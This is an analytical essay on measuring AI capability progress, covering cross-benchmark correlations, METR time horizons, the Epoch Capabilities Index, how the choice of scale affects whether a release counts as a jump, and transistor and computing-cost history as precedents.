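Some training choices seem to raise one skill at the expense of another. In Hardy and colleagues' data, models trained to follow instructions did much better on the skill specific to an instruction-following test, and worse on the skill specific to a test of "soft" reasoning. Burnell and colleagues had also found that models trained on instructions tended to reason better but were worse at plain language modelling. These results don't come from controlled experiments, so other differences between the models could explain them.

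Krakauer makes the stronger claim that models gain in one area at the expense of another, which he infers from negative correlations in seven of the ten pairs of tests once he removes the general factor. Most of this negative correlation is probably an artefact of removing that factor. The factor was close to a plain average of the five tests, and a model that scores above its own average on some tests must score below it on others. With five tests, this alone would produce an average correlation of about −0.25, and Krakauer found −0.24. The pattern among the pairs may still be informative, because competition mathematics and hard science questions stayed positively correlated, as did school arithmetic and programming.

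The choice of models can also make skills look more closely related than they are. Many leaderboard entries are variants of a few original models, so thousands of entries may represent far fewer independent cases. Companies might also release only the models that do well in their own tests, so a model that improved sharply in one skill but got worse in several others might never appear in the data.

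### Skills that the tests leave out

Most benchmarks use questions or tasks that are easy to mark, which favours mathematics, programming and written questions. Krakauer's five core tests, for example, are two sets of mathematics problems and one set each of programming problems, science questions and questions from many academic subjects. If several tests measure nearly the same thing, the first factor may mostly reflect that overlap.

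Haznitrama and colleagues gave ten models three tests adapted from psychology: solving visual puzzles, searching boxes for hidden tokens, and noticing when the rule for sorting cards had changed. The models' overall scores on these tests had a correlation of 0.86 with their average scores on standard benchmarks, so models that did well on one set generally did well on the other. But scores on the picture version of the visual puzzles had a correlation of only 0.09 with the same average, which suggests that the usual general factor is a poor predictor of this skill. Ten models are too few to be sure of the exact number.

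The models struggled most with images. In one version of the search game, GPT-5 scored 0.63 out of 1 from pictures alone and 0.99 when the researchers added a written description that contained no new information about the game. People did about equally well with or without the description.

*AGC-Bench* covers creative work and found a common creativity factor across its tasks. The factor remained after adjusting for the models' skill at unfamiliar letter puzzles, a rough measure of reasoning. This is evidence of a common factor outside mathematics and code, but it also suggests that creativity is at least partly distinct from reasoning ability.

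Benchmarks still leave out large parts of ordinary work. METR, an organisation that tests what AI systems can do on their own, points out that management and nursing are the two most common highly paid occupations in the United States, and that benchmarks barely test their main skills. The bias could also be in the other direction, because a benchmark gets more attention when the best models do badly on it.

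### Scores can rise together without jumping together

Averaging depends on the correlation between steps, however, and these studies measure the correlation between scores. In the invented table, the gains from one model to the next are:

| | Maths | Code | Writing |
|---|---|---|---|
| First to second | 5 | 15 | 5 |
| Second to third | 15 | 5 | 5 |
| Third to fourth | 5 | 5 | 15 |
| Fourth to fifth | 15 | 15 | 15 |

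The correlation between the gains in any two subjects is exactly zero, so a model's gain in maths doesn't help predict its gain in writing. Yet the scores have correlations of about 0.95, only because all three subjects improve every year. The first factor explains 97% of the variation in scores but only 33% of the variation in gains, the minimum possible with three subjects.

We need the second percentage. The formula for the first factor's share has the same form as the earlier formula for how much variance survives averaging. If researchers calculated the share from steps, they would directly measure how much averaging smooths those steps.

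Epoch AI also warns that, in its own comparisons, benchmarks that cover a long period have higher correlations because models released years apart differ on almost any task.

We can partly correct for this by subtracting the score we would expect from a model's release date. In the invented table, removing a straight-line trend from each column cuts the average correlation from 0.96 to 0.07. When Krakauer did the same with real scores, the average correlation was still 0.71, and the first factor explained 77% of the variation, down from 90%. Real models that score higher than expected for their release date on one test therefore tend to do so on others, and the general upward trend can't fully explain the correlation.

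But a model can be ahead of schedule without having made a sudden gain. Developers release small, cheap models alongside large ones, and the small ones will be behind schedule on nearly everything. Krakauer corrected for date and Kearns for size. Correcting for both would probably leave a lower correlation than either found.

### Uneven gains at single releases

We can also check whether skills rise together within a single model release. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1-preview, its first reasoning model, which works through many intermediate steps before it answers. OpenAI's *Learning to Reason with LLMs* (2024) compared it with GPT-4o, the company's leading model until then. On a set of competition mathematics problems, the score rose from about 60% to 85%. In programming contests, the new model would have beaten 62% of human competitors, up from 11%. Scores rose less on MMLU, a broad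 test of academic knowledge (from 88% to 91%), and on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions that OpenAI published soon afterwards (from about 38% to 43%). People who compared the two models' answers preferred the new one for mathematics and programming, but not for some kinds of writing.

MMLU scores had little room to rise, so the share of remaining errors eliminated is a fairer comparison. That share was over 60% in mathematics, about a quarter on MMLU and less than a tenth on SimpleQA, so score ceilings don't explain the difference. Mathematics and code jumped together, while factual recall and writing changed little.

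Krakauer's analysis offers weak support for this. On a set of four tests, the first factor's share fell from 80% among models from mid-2024 to 64% among those released from September 2024 onwards. A second factor seemed to separate long chains of reasoning from breadth of knowledge. But the later group had only four models, too few for a statistical test, and Krakauer treats the second factor as tentative until there is more data.

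GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI began to release in September 2026, is a more recent case. ARC-AGI-3 is the latest version of the unfamiliar puzzles inspired by Chollet's definition of intelligence. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, reports in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026) that Astra scored 62.7% with its Standard harness, the software that connects any model to the puzzles. The best score in July had been 30.16%, by Claude Opus 5. On Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard academic questions, Astra scored 57.2% with tools, while Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, released two days earlier, scored 65.0%.

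The record for unfamiliar puzzles more than doubled in about six weeks, but the same release left the record for academic questions unchanged. This comparison is weaker than the one for o1-preview because it involves models from two companies. Astra could have scored much higher than OpenAI's previous model on academic questions and still finished behind Anthropic's model. Differences in the tools the models used might also explain some of the gap. To measure how much Astra improved on its predecessor, we would need the predecessor's scores on both tests under the same conditions.

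Both cases are also hand-picked. People are more likely to notice a release with very uneven gains than one that improved everything by a similar amount, just as AI Impacts' contributors noticed technologies with abrupt-looking graphs.

### Time horizons in different fields

METR's time-horizon measurements allow AI skills in different fields to be compared over several years. A model's time horizon is the length of task it can complete at a stated success rate, usually 50%, where length is the time a skilled human would need. Horizons in different fields share a unit, unlike percentage scores on separate tests. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) estimates them from nine existing benchmarks and from data on Tesla's self-driving system.

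| Field | Time horizon in 2025 | Time to double |
|---|---|---|
| Software, mathematics contests and science questions | Roughly 50 to 200 minutes or more | 2 to 6 months |
| Using a computer through its screen or a web browser | 40 to 100 times shorter | Similar |
| Tesla's self-driving system | Measured differently | About 20 months |

The horizon doubled about every three months in one mathematics contest, the fastest case, and about every twenty months in self-driving, the slowest. Over twenty months, the mathematics horizon would grow about a hundredfold while the self-driving horizon doubled. Fields can therefore progress at very different rates, even though METR found no field in which exponential growth was clearly slowing down.

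Computer use improved about as quickly as software and mathematics but was around two years behind. The paper introducing OSWorld, a computer-use benchmark, reported that 75% of the failures it examined involved inaccurate mouse clicks. If clicking was the main obstacle, better clicking could have raised the score a great deal without making the models any better at mathematics. Epoch AI also noted that the best systems at the time managed little more than 40% of OSWorld's tasks, which take people a median of about two minutes, but could quickly find information in texts that most people would need days to read.

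In September 2026, METR's tracker, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, still described time horizons in different domains as following similar exponential trends at very different levels. METR expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to differ by factors of thousands or more.

Similar doubling times are only weak evidence that jumps in different fields coincide. METR fits a fairly smooth line to each field, and two lines can have the same slope even if the jumps behind them came in different months. A lag of two years suggests that many did. The estimates are also rough, because for several benchmarks METR had only overall scores and had to assume how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. METR also warns that people may create benchmarks mainly in fields where they expect progress soon, which would make growth look fast everywhere.

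### How closely the steps move together

The steps appear to be positively correlated, but less strongly than the scores are. Skills seem to improve in clusters. Mathematics and programming jumped together in 2024, while factual recall, writing, vision and computer use have improved more independently.

When skills improve in clusters, averaging them smooths out less of the variation in their progress. Suppose 100 skills fall into four equal groups, and the skills in each group always move together but the groups move independently. The average correlation between pairs of skills is only 0.24, but the average of all 100 behaves as if there were four skills, so its yearly steps vary half as much as a single skill's. If all 100 skills moved independently, the average's steps would vary a tenth as much as a single skill's.

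For the skills that benchmarks cover, a correlation of 0.2 to 0.6 between steps in different skills seems plausible. This range is a judgement, not a statistical estimate. The upper end allows for the correlations of 0.71 and 0.48 that remained after Krakauer and Kearns made their separate corrections, and the lower end puts more weight on the uneven releases and the lag in computer use. At these correlations, the average of 100 skills would vary from a little under half to a little over three quarters as much as a single skill. General capability would therefore be smoother than its parts, but much less smooth than if the skills improved independently.

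The true figure could lie outside that range, especially for work that nobody has tested. Researchers could narrow the range by running successive models from one developer on the same broad set of tests, with the same tools and budget, and calculating the correlations between gains on different tests. The set would have to include tests of writing, vision and everyday work that are hard enough for a large gain to show.

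## Measuring a jump in general capability without a natural unit

A broad set of tests could show which skills improved at a given release, but not by how much. We can measure a jump in height or speed because a metre or a knot is the same size anywhere on its scale, but test scores usually show only which of two systems is better. Any rescaling that keeps the systems in the same order is then equally valid, and rescaling can create or remove a jump.

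METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) provides figures for an example. Its table of January 2026 includes these 50% time horizons:

| Model | Release | Time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 60 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 214 minutes |

We can ask how far ahead of trend GPT-5 was, using AI Impacts' formula. The first two models are 1.95 years apart, and GPT-5 followed 0.45 years later. If we count in minutes:

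*earlier rate = (60 − 3.5) ÷ 1.95 = 29 minutes a year*

*lead = (214 − 60) ÷ 29 − 0.45 = 4.9 years*

If we count in doublings, the horizon doubled 4.1 times between the first two models and 1.84 times between the second and third:

*earlier rate = 4.1 ÷ 1.95 = 2.1 doublings a year*

*lead = 1.84 ÷ 2.1 − 0.45 = 0.4 years*

The example exaggerates both leads because it skips a record. OpenAI's o3 had reached 121 minutes in April 2025. Measured from that record, GPT-5's lead is 1.3 years on a scale of minutes and about ten days on a scale of doublings. So whether GPT-5 was a noticeable jump or almost exactly on time still depends on the scale.

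Shifting or stretching the scale, such as by adding 100 to every score or multiplying every score by seven, doesn't change the number of years the formula gives. The formula therefore doesn't need a true zero or a meaningful unit. But it does need equal distances on the scale to stand for equal improvements, as they do on a thermometer, where going from 20 to 30 degrees is as much warming as going from 30 to 40. *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y-axis*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that no measure of AI capability meets this condition. Without it, we could use almost any scale that puts the models in the right order. For example, we could score each record-breaking model by its release date, and then no model would ever be ahead of trend.

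Narrow metrics have a milder version of the problem. Nobody disputes that the SS Great Eastern was about six times as large as earlier ships, although how many years ahead of the trend it was depends on the curve we assume. With AI, we can't say that one model is six times as capable as another until we decide what to count.

### The share of tasks solved

The simplest measure is the percentage of tasks a model gets right. One problem is that every test has a floor and a ceiling. Ho, Denain and colleagues point out in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) that the first GPT and GPT-2 would both score zero on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, although GPT-2 was much more capable. At the other end, the successor to a model that scores 98% can gain at most two points, however much better it is.

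Even between a test's floor and ceiling, the value of a ten-point gain depends on the task and the starting score. Nearly all of an autopilot's value comes from the last fraction of a percent of accuracy, so one that gives the right commands 90% of the time is useless. But a system that made scientific breakthroughs on 1% of its attempts would already be extremely valuable.

The way researchers mark a test can also make steady progress look sudden. Suppose a task takes several steps, the model has the same chance of getting each step right, and the answer counts only if every step is correct. The chance of success is then the accuracy per step multiplied by itself once for each step:

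| Accuracy per step | Ten-step task | Thirty-step task |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 11% | 0.1% |
| 85% | 20% | 0.8% |
| 90% | 35% | 4% |
| 95% | 60% | 21% |
| 99% | 90% | 74% |

Someone who saw only the last column would think the ability was missing and then appeared. This possible misreading is central to a dispute about "emergent" abilities, such as adding long numbers, which small language models seemed to lack and larger ones to acquire abruptly. In 2023 Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo argued that strict marking produced much of this effect. When they gave partial credit for nearly correct answers to arithmetic problems, the sudden improvements mostly became gradual.

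One reply is that partial credit measures the wrong thing. A program with one wrong line may not run, so its user experiences a jump when the model starts getting every line right. Another reply comes from Zhengxiao Du and colleagues (2024), who found that on some tasks models performed no better than chance until their error at predicting text fell below a certain level, even under gradual marking. Strict marking therefore explains some apparent jumps but probably not all of them. A jump in the percentage of tasks solved may come from the marking, from a change in the model, or from both.

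### Ratings from contests

Chess ratings avoid some of these problems because they have a fixed meaning. In the Elo system, a player's expected result depends only on the difference between the two ratings:

*chance of A beating B = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^((B's rating − A's rating) ÷ 400))*

In the Elo rating system, a 400-point lead always means odds of ten to one, whether the players are beginners or champions. Researchers can rate language models the same way, by asking people which of two answers they prefer or by checking which model does better on a set of problems.

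Comparing odds of success works well when winning is all that matters, but it can badly exaggerate differences in underlying ability. The best chess programs practically never lose to people, largely because they never make clear mistakes. Their odds of winning are enormous, yet it would be strange to call them thousands of times better at chess. The same problem arises with test scores. If one pupil gets six questions out of ten right and another gets four, their odds of a correct answer are 3 to 2 and 2 to 3. The first pupil's odds are 2.25 times the second's, but few teachers would conclude that the first is 2.25 times as good at mathematics.

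A small improvement that removes a model's last few errors could therefore produce a huge jump in its rating. Ratings can also understate the difference between two nearly perfect players, who draw most of their games and so end up with almost the same rating. Chess organisers deal with this by starting games between the strongest programs from unbalanced positions, but the ratings then measure skill at a slightly different game.

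### The length of tasks

METR's time horizon seems more promising because hours have a true zero and a fixed length. METR asks skilled people to do each task and records how long they take. As a review with the same title as METR's original paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, explains, the length of a task is the geometric mean of the times of those who succeeded. (A geometric mean averages in multiples, so the average of one hour and four hours is two.) METR then gives the tasks to a model and fits a curve to its successes and failures:

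*chance of success = σ(α × (log h − log t))*

Here *t* is the task's length, *h* is the model's time horizon, and σ is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a probability. The parameter α sets how steeply the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. When a task is exactly as long as the horizon, the expression in brackets is zero, so the chance of success is 50%.

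A model's estimated time horizon depends on which tasks METR uses to measure it. For the January 2026 version, METR enlarged its collection from 170 tasks to 228 and corrected or removed some of the old ones. The estimate for one version of GPT-4 fell by 57%, and the estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%. The estimated doubling time for horizons since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131, so progress looked faster although no model had changed. The doubling time was 89 days when measured from 2024 and 196 days when measured from 2019. In March 2026, METR corrected its statistical model again, which cut the estimated horizons of recent models by up to 20%.

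The upper end of the scale is especially uncertain. According to METR's *February 2026 progress report*, the original tasks mostly took people eight hours or less. The enlarged collection has 31 tasks of eight hours or more, but METR timed people on only five of these and estimated the rest. METR put the horizon of Claude Opus 4.5 at 320 minutes, with a range from 170 to 729. By May 2026, METR described any value above 16 hours on its tracker as unreliable with the current tasks. A very large jump beyond that point would therefore show up only as a horizon of at least 16 hours.

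An hour is also a less fixed unit than it looks, because the length of a task depends on who does it. *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y-axis* cites METR's finding that its engineers completed some maintenance tasks on its own code about ten times as fast as the people it hired to set the baseline times. The essay also describes how a model can do better on the tasks but get a lower score. If we change the data so that Claude Opus 4.6 succeeds at every short task it had failed, its time horizon falls by about a quarter. Perfect results on short tasks make the single fitted curve steeper, so it crosses 50% success at a shorter task length.

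Perhaps the most serious difficulty is deciding whether to measure progress in minutes or in doublings. The essay gives horizons of 293 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5 and 719 for Opus 4.6, released about ten weeks apart. If capability is proportional to minutes, that one update was a bigger advance than everything from the first computers to Opus 4.5, which is hard to believe. Doublings also have some support from research showing that people's times on a task tend to vary in multiples. A somewhat harder problem takes several times as long, so a tenfold difference in time need not mean a tenfold difference in ability. Doublings are the more sensible choice, though the data don't require it.

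### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The ECI tries to put all models and all benchmarks on one scale. Ho and colleagues, who developed the method at Epoch AI and Google DeepMind, assume that a model's score on a benchmark depends on how its capability compares with the benchmark's difficulty:

*score of model m on benchmark b = σ(α_b × (C_m − D_b))*

C_m is the model's capability, D_b is the benchmark's difficulty, and α_b is the benchmark's slope, which sets how sharply the benchmark separates weaker models from stronger ones. If the slope is 1, a model scores 50% when its capability equals the difficulty, 73% when its capability is one unit higher, and 88% when it is two units higher.

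A computer searches for the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that best reproduce the known scores. Ho and colleagues used 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible pairs of model and benchmark. The method can still compare two models that were never tested on the same benchmark, as long as shared benchmarks link them through other models. This lets researchers follow progress for years, even though most benchmarks quickly become too easy.

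The zero and the unit of the capability scale are arbitrary. In the original paper GPT-5 had a capability of 2.65, while the public index sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. This choice doesn't affect the size of a jump in years, but the shape of the S-curve does, because it determines how much capability a given gain in score represents. The method assumes that every benchmark's curve has the same shape, apart from being shifted or stretched. *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y-axis* points out that without this assumption, the data would give us only the order of the models.

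The ECI agrees fairly well with METR's time horizon if we count the horizon in doublings. Ho and colleagues could predict most of the variation in the logarithm of the horizon from a model's capability (an R² of 0.85, where 1 would be perfect). In their equation, the horizon doubles with about every 4.5 points on today's index. So a straight line on the ECI and an exponential curve in minutes are largely the same trend drawn on two scales. The agreement is reassuring about the order of the models, but we can't use it to decide which scale has the right distances between them.

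### Computing power and money

Two other units, computing power and money, have fixed meanings outside AI. The first measures an improvement by how much more computing power developers would have needed to get the same result with the old methods. In principle this needs only the order of the models, since we just look for an older-style model that performs equally well and compare the bills. In practice, nobody has trained an older-style model large enough to match the newest ones, so researchers must extrapolate. Ho and colleagues use a simple relationship:

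*capability = k × log(training compute) + b*

The number *k* measures how much extra computing helps, and *b* rises as methods improve. By their estimate, the best models gained 0.55 units of capability a year. With *k* at its average value of 0.168, that equals the gain from using about 26 times as much computing. But they could estimate *k* from only three families of Llama models, with four models in each, and the three values ranged from 0.12 to 0.20. Across that range, the equivalent increase in computing runs from 16 to 98 times. The relationship may also change with scale, in which case a single *k* would be wrong.

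Money has an advantage as a measure because people already use it to compare very different goods. Todd (2026), in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, finds that the combined revenue of frontier AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, and was growing at an annual rate of eightfold in early 2026. But revenue depends on adoption and prices as well as capability, and Todd notes that competition can push prices well below what a product is worth to its users.

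The growth of combined revenue can also speed up when no single company's growth does. According to Todd, OpenAI's revenue had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic's tenfold. If two such companies start with 90% and 10% of the market and grow 3.5-fold and tenfold a year, their combined revenue grows 4.2-fold in the first year and 5.1-fold in the second, because the faster-growing company makes up more of the total. Money is a poor unit for detecting a jump in what the best system can do, though it is a good one for measuring the effects of AI.

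### The formula applied to the index

The ECI is therefore the most useful single scale for this purpose, despite its assumptions, because it covers the most kinds of test and the most models. Epoch AI publishes the scores, and those given here are as of 1 September 2026. GPT-4 scored 126.2 in March 2023, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet raised the record to 130.0 in June 2024, an average gain of 3.0 points a year. In September 2024 OpenAI released two reasoning models on the same day, o1-preview and the smaller o1-mini. The smaller model set a new record of 136.6, while o1-preview scored 135.8.

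| New record | Gain over last record | Earlier rate | Time since last record | Lead over trend |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1-mini (September 2024) | 6.6 points | 3.0 a year | 0.23 years | 2.0 years |
| o1 (December 2024) | 6.0 points | 3.0 a year | 0.26 years | 1.7 years |
| GPT-6 Astra (September 2026) | 4.5 points | 14 a year | 0.24 years | about a month |

The second row keeps the old rate, following AI Impacts' method, but two surprising records in a row generally count as a new, faster trend. A faster trend fits the later records on Epoch AI's list, none of which was more than about seven weeks early at 14 points a year. Epoch AI later scored GPT-6 Astra at 167, compared with 162.5 for Claude Fable 5 in June. That puts Astra a month ahead of the trend (slightly less at 15 points a year), which means very little because the 90% range for Fable 5 alone runs from 159.3 to 165.8.

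The two-year lead of o1-mini is much less certain than it looks. In a slightly older edition of the index, GPT-4 scored 125.8 and o1-preview scored 135.9, which makes o1-preview 1.6 years early. More importantly, the range for GPT-4's score runs from 120.8 to 130.1. If we use the lowest score, progress before o1-mini was more than twice as fast, and the lead shrinks to about eight months. The highest score implies no progress between GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so the formula can't be used to calculate a lead.

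Companies can also measure their own models. *Over eight months of progress in two* examines a version of the index that Anthropic calculated for Claude Mythos Preview, a model from early 2026. Eight months of progress in two months would be a lead of about six months. The article suggests that Anthropic may have worked harder on its own benchmarks, which would inflate the score. It also considers whether the model used an unusually large amount of computing, in which case later models might return to a slower pace. According to *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, a set of notes on the method, Anthropic's version uses hundreds of mostly internal benchmarks with few links to the public ones, so its scores are not directly comparable with Epoch AI's.

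### A step, a faster trend or a change in the tests

A jump and an acceleration can look alike for a while, but a trend may return to its old rate after a jump, whereas an acceleration keeps moving it further from the old line.

To test for accelerations, Ho and colleagues fit two straight lines to the record scores, use a computer to choose the date on which the slope changes, and report an acceleration if the second slope is at least twice the first. In simulated data with a moderate amount of noise, the test detected a doubling of the rate within two or three months, but it also gave a false alarm in 38% of simulations where the rate had not changed. On the real scores, it found that the rate rose in April 2024 from 0.352 to 0.689 units a year. The second rate is 1.95 times the first, just below the threshold.

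Later results from Epoch AI are similar. *Frontier AI capabilities accelerated* estimates progress at about 8 points a year before April 2024 and 15 afterwards, while *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports a smaller acceleration in October 2024, of 40% in METR's time horizons. These analyses compared slopes and weren't designed to look for a step. If the trend lines before and after the change have to meet, a real step in September 2024 might also pull the estimated change of slope earlier, which could explain why the April estimate comes before the first reasoning models.

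Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted eight kinds of curve to the early part of each series and checked how well each one predicted the next six months. On the ECI, the time horizon and a combined index of mathematics tests, separate lines for reasoning models and other models predicted best. In that fit, reasoning models brought a one-off jump and then improved two to three times as fast as other models. Several smoothly accelerating curves predicted individual series about as well, so the results can also be read without a jump.

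Epoch AI's more recent lines suggest a jump of 4.7 points, the gap between the line for reasoning models and the line for other models on the day OpenAI released o1-mini. That is roughly nine months of progress at the slower line's rate, less than half of the two-year lead in the table. The lead is smaller mainly because the slower line includes non-reasoning models released later, which improved faster than the models of 2023 had. The slower line also rises about 6 points a year, not 3. o1-mini was still within the 90% range that Epoch AI calculates for the next non-reasoning model, so the first reasoning model alone would not have been convincing evidence of a break.

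*General capability and capabilities generally have no good y-axis* suggests that a change in benchmarks could explain the apparent speed-up. Around the time reasoning models arrived, researchers introduced many new benchmarks in mathematics, programming and long chains of reasoning, where these models are strongest. The new benchmarks separate models about 1.5 times as sharply as the old ones, so the same progress might look faster on them. METR's tasks also change in kind as they get harder. The easiest quarter are mostly single actions in software, and the rest are longer projects that depend on getting many actions right. The trend in time horizons bends upwards at about the point where models finish the first kind and start on the second. If this is right, the two measures share the same flaw, so they don't confirm each other.

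A fourth series in Epoch AI's analysis, based on a set of machine-learning problems called WeirdML, showed no acceleration. This fits the essay's explanation, because WeirdML is a single test rather than several joined together. But it fits equally well with Epoch AI's suggestion that developers had not trained models for the test's conditions, which allow only five attempts and no outside tools. The series also had only about a year of data from before reasoning models.

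New benchmarks can't fully explain the jump, because o1-preview's large gain over GPT-4o in competition mathematics was measured on the same set of problems. AI performance in mathematics and programming improved suddenly at the end of 2024. It is much less clear how far general capability also jumped, since Epoch AI acknowledges that its three accelerating measures are concentrated in those fields.

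A more recent case shows how much the choice of tests can matter. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, revised its Intelligence Index in September 2026. Artificial Analysis (2026) scored GPT-6 Astra 6 points higher than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, on the new version. The two models had performed similarly on the previous version, according to OODA Loop's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra on Artificial Analysis benchmarks*. The revision may well have improved the index, but it accounts for most of the 6-point gain.

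### Does a ten-year threshold make sense for AI?

All of these leads are far shorter than AI Impacts' ten-year minimum. This is only weak evidence that AI progress is smooth, because a ten-year lead is almost impossible on a scale that is so new and changes so fast.

At 14 points a year, a jump of more than ten years' progress would be more than 140 points. The whole range on Epoch AI's list is about 108 points, from 54 for the weakest model, a small open model from April 2023, to 162.5 for Claude Fable 5. Time horizons give even stranger results. If they double every 196 days, ten years of progress multiplies them by about 400,000, so a model with a five-hour horizon would have to jump to tasks that take a person more than two centuries. If they double every 89 days, the tasks would take a person over a billion years.

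The threshold suited trends that ran for centuries, in which ten years was a short time. The ECI's main series begins only in 2023. Epoch AI has extended it back to December 2021 but warns that the values before 2023 are very uncertain. AlexNet was also hard to judge because the record before it was short.

We could instead measure a jump by its share of all the progress in a series, but this exaggerates jumps in short series, where any step takes up a bigger share. The 6.6 points of o1-mini are 18% of the progress from GPT-4 to Claude Fable 5, more than the average of 14% for the large, robust jumps in AI Impacts' record. But there are only seventeen steps between GPT-4 and Fable 5, so even perfectly regular progress would give each of them 6%.

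A better threshold would depend on why we want to know. If the concern is surprise, a lead of one or two years might be enough now. Two years of progress at the current rate is 28 points, about the difference between the Claude 3.5 Sonnet of October 2024 and Claude Fable 5. A model that far ahead of its rivals would still worry most people, even though the jump would be only a fifth of the official minimum for a discontinuity.

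### How to check the next release

The safest way to avoid picking a scale because it gives a convenient result is to choose the scale before the model comes out. Epoch AI's trend line, extended beyond its data, gives an expected record of 170 on 1 January 2027, with a 90% range from 166 to 176. A score of 180 on that date would be about eight and a half months ahead of the line and clearly outside the range. A score of 174 would be about three and a half months ahead, but too close to the line to count as a jump. This index generally can't detect leads of less than about half a year.

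To tell whether a new model is a jump, researchers need to compare it with earlier models scored in the same edition of the index. Globaia, a website that charts Epoch AI's data, puts the current frontier at 174, which would be slightly above Epoch AI's range for October 2026. But it also puts GPT-4 at 122, while Epoch AI's September list has it at 126, so the two sets of scores may not be on the same scale.

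They should also use at least two units that don't rely on the same tests. The ECI and the time horizon are a reasonable pair, provided that the horizon is measured in doublings and somebody checks how many software and mathematics tasks the two share. If a model is a year early on one and on time on the other, the most likely explanation is a jump in particular skills. Publishing the scores on each test would help identify those skills.

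We measure the step and the slope separately. The step is the difference between the new record and what the old trend predicted for that day. Measuring the slope requires several more records, because a single new model can't establish that the trend has changed. It is better to measure progress per day than per release, since a company that releases the same improvements in smaller pieces has not made faster progress.

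Finally, the tests must still include tasks too hard for the models being tested. In METR's collection, a doubling of the time horizon corresponds to a gain of about 6% in the overall score, or around fourteen tasks. Once a model has solved nearly all of the long tasks, a few lucky or unlucky attempts can change its measured horizon by hours. The result is then only a lower limit on the model's ability, so a score that seems on trend can't rule out a jump.

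## How the transistor and the laser reached different trends at different times

A jump in general AI capability should appear on many separate tests at about the same time. The transistor (an electronic switch and amplifier) and the laser (a source of very orderly light) are probably the closest precedents for a single advance that makes AI better at many skills. Both are enabling technologies, which make improvement possible in many other products, and each eventually improved many different measures. But their uses arrived over several decades, and most of the trends researchers have measured did not jump.

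### The transistor, from hearing aids to computers

John Bardeen and Walter Brattain made the first transistor at Bell Labs in December 1947. It could do the work of a vacuum tube, which was bigger, used more power and eventually burned out. Hearing aids with transistors went on sale at the end of 1952, and a pocket-sized transistor radio followed in 1954. *Two Centuries of Productivity Growth in Computing* (Nordhaus, 2007) dates the transistor's introduction into computers to between 1953 and 1956. In 1958 Jack Kilby built the first integrated circuit, which combined several components on one piece of material, and by 1971 manufacturers could fit a whole processor on a chip.

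This order makes sense given how many transistors each product needed. The first transistor hearing aid had one, alongside two tubes, and the pocket radio had four. Early transistor computers had from about a hundred to several hundred, and later ones had tens of thousands. If each transistor has a 0.1% chance of failing in a given month, and one failure stops the whole product, the radio has a 99.6% chance of getting through the month. A computer with 800 transistors has a 45% chance, and one with 10,000 has almost none. Transistors can therefore be reliable enough for a radio years before they are reliable enough for a large computer. People who wore hearing aids also had an unusually strong reason to pay for a small device that used little battery power.

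Nordhaus also estimated how quickly the cost of a standard amount of calculation fell in each period, using prices and speeds he collected for 253 computing devices. The table converts his logarithmic rates to ordinary percentages.

| Period beginning | Fall in cost per year | New technology around that time |
|---|---|---|
| 1945 | 36% | Computers with vacuum tubes |
| 1955 | 35% | Computers with transistors |
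| 1965 | 30% | Integrated circuits |
| 1975 | 19% | Microprocessors |
| 1985 | 52% | Personal computers already on sale |
| 1995 | 46% | The web |

Before 1945, the cost of computing had hardly fallen at all. The major break in the trend came around 1944, three years before the first transistor, when engineers were replacing moving parts with electronics. When computers began using transistors in the 1950s, the cost kept falling at about the same rate. The estimated change in that rate in 1955 is much smaller than its margin of error, so Nordhaus' data are consistent with a modest change in either direction. The fastest progress began more than a decade after the first microprocessor, and Nordhaus could not explain the slowdown that came before it.

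Electricity use followed a different pattern. Koomey, Berard and colleagues (2011), in *Implications of Historical Trends in the Electrical Efficiency of Computing*, combined Nordhaus' figures with measurements of each machine's power use. The number of calculations per kilowatt-hour doubled every 1.35 years from 1946 to 1958, when nearly all the computers in their sample used tubes. It rose even faster while manufacturers were switching to transistors, then more slowly once they had switched. Among machines released between 1959 and 1961, the most efficient did about a hundred times as many calculations per kilowatt-hour as the least efficient.

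In the same machines and the same years, then, the transistor sped up progress in efficiency without visibly speeding up progress in cost. It may still have been important to the cost trend. Tubes gave off a lot of heat, which made computers unreliable, so without transistors the cost of computing might have stopped falling so quickly. An invention whose main effect is to keep a trend going can be essential to that trend without visibly changing it.

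Such continuity seems fairly common in information technology. Heebyung Koh and Christopher Magee (2006) divided the field into storing, transporting and transforming information, and assembled more than a century of data on each. They found generally continuous progress, whichever devices were in use. *Superexponential Long-term Trends in Information Technology* uses the same three functions. Its data on transforming information run from mechanical calculators through tubes and transistors to integrated circuits, and its data on storage run from punched cards to optical discs. As its title suggests, growth was faster than exponential over the long run. The continuity is partly due to measuring a function instead of a device, since a new device only enters the data when it can compete with the old ones. The pace can also change without a famous invention. According to Coyle and Hampton (2023),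 in *Twenty-first century progress in computing*, the cost of computation has kept falling quickly, though more slowly since the mid-2010s.

### The laser, a device without a market

Theodore Maiman operated the first laser on 16 May 1960 at Hughes Research Laboratories in California by shining a flash lamp on a ruby rod with silvered surfaces. A laser stores energy in a material and uses that energy to amplify light passing through the material. This gives much more control over the light than heating something until it glows.

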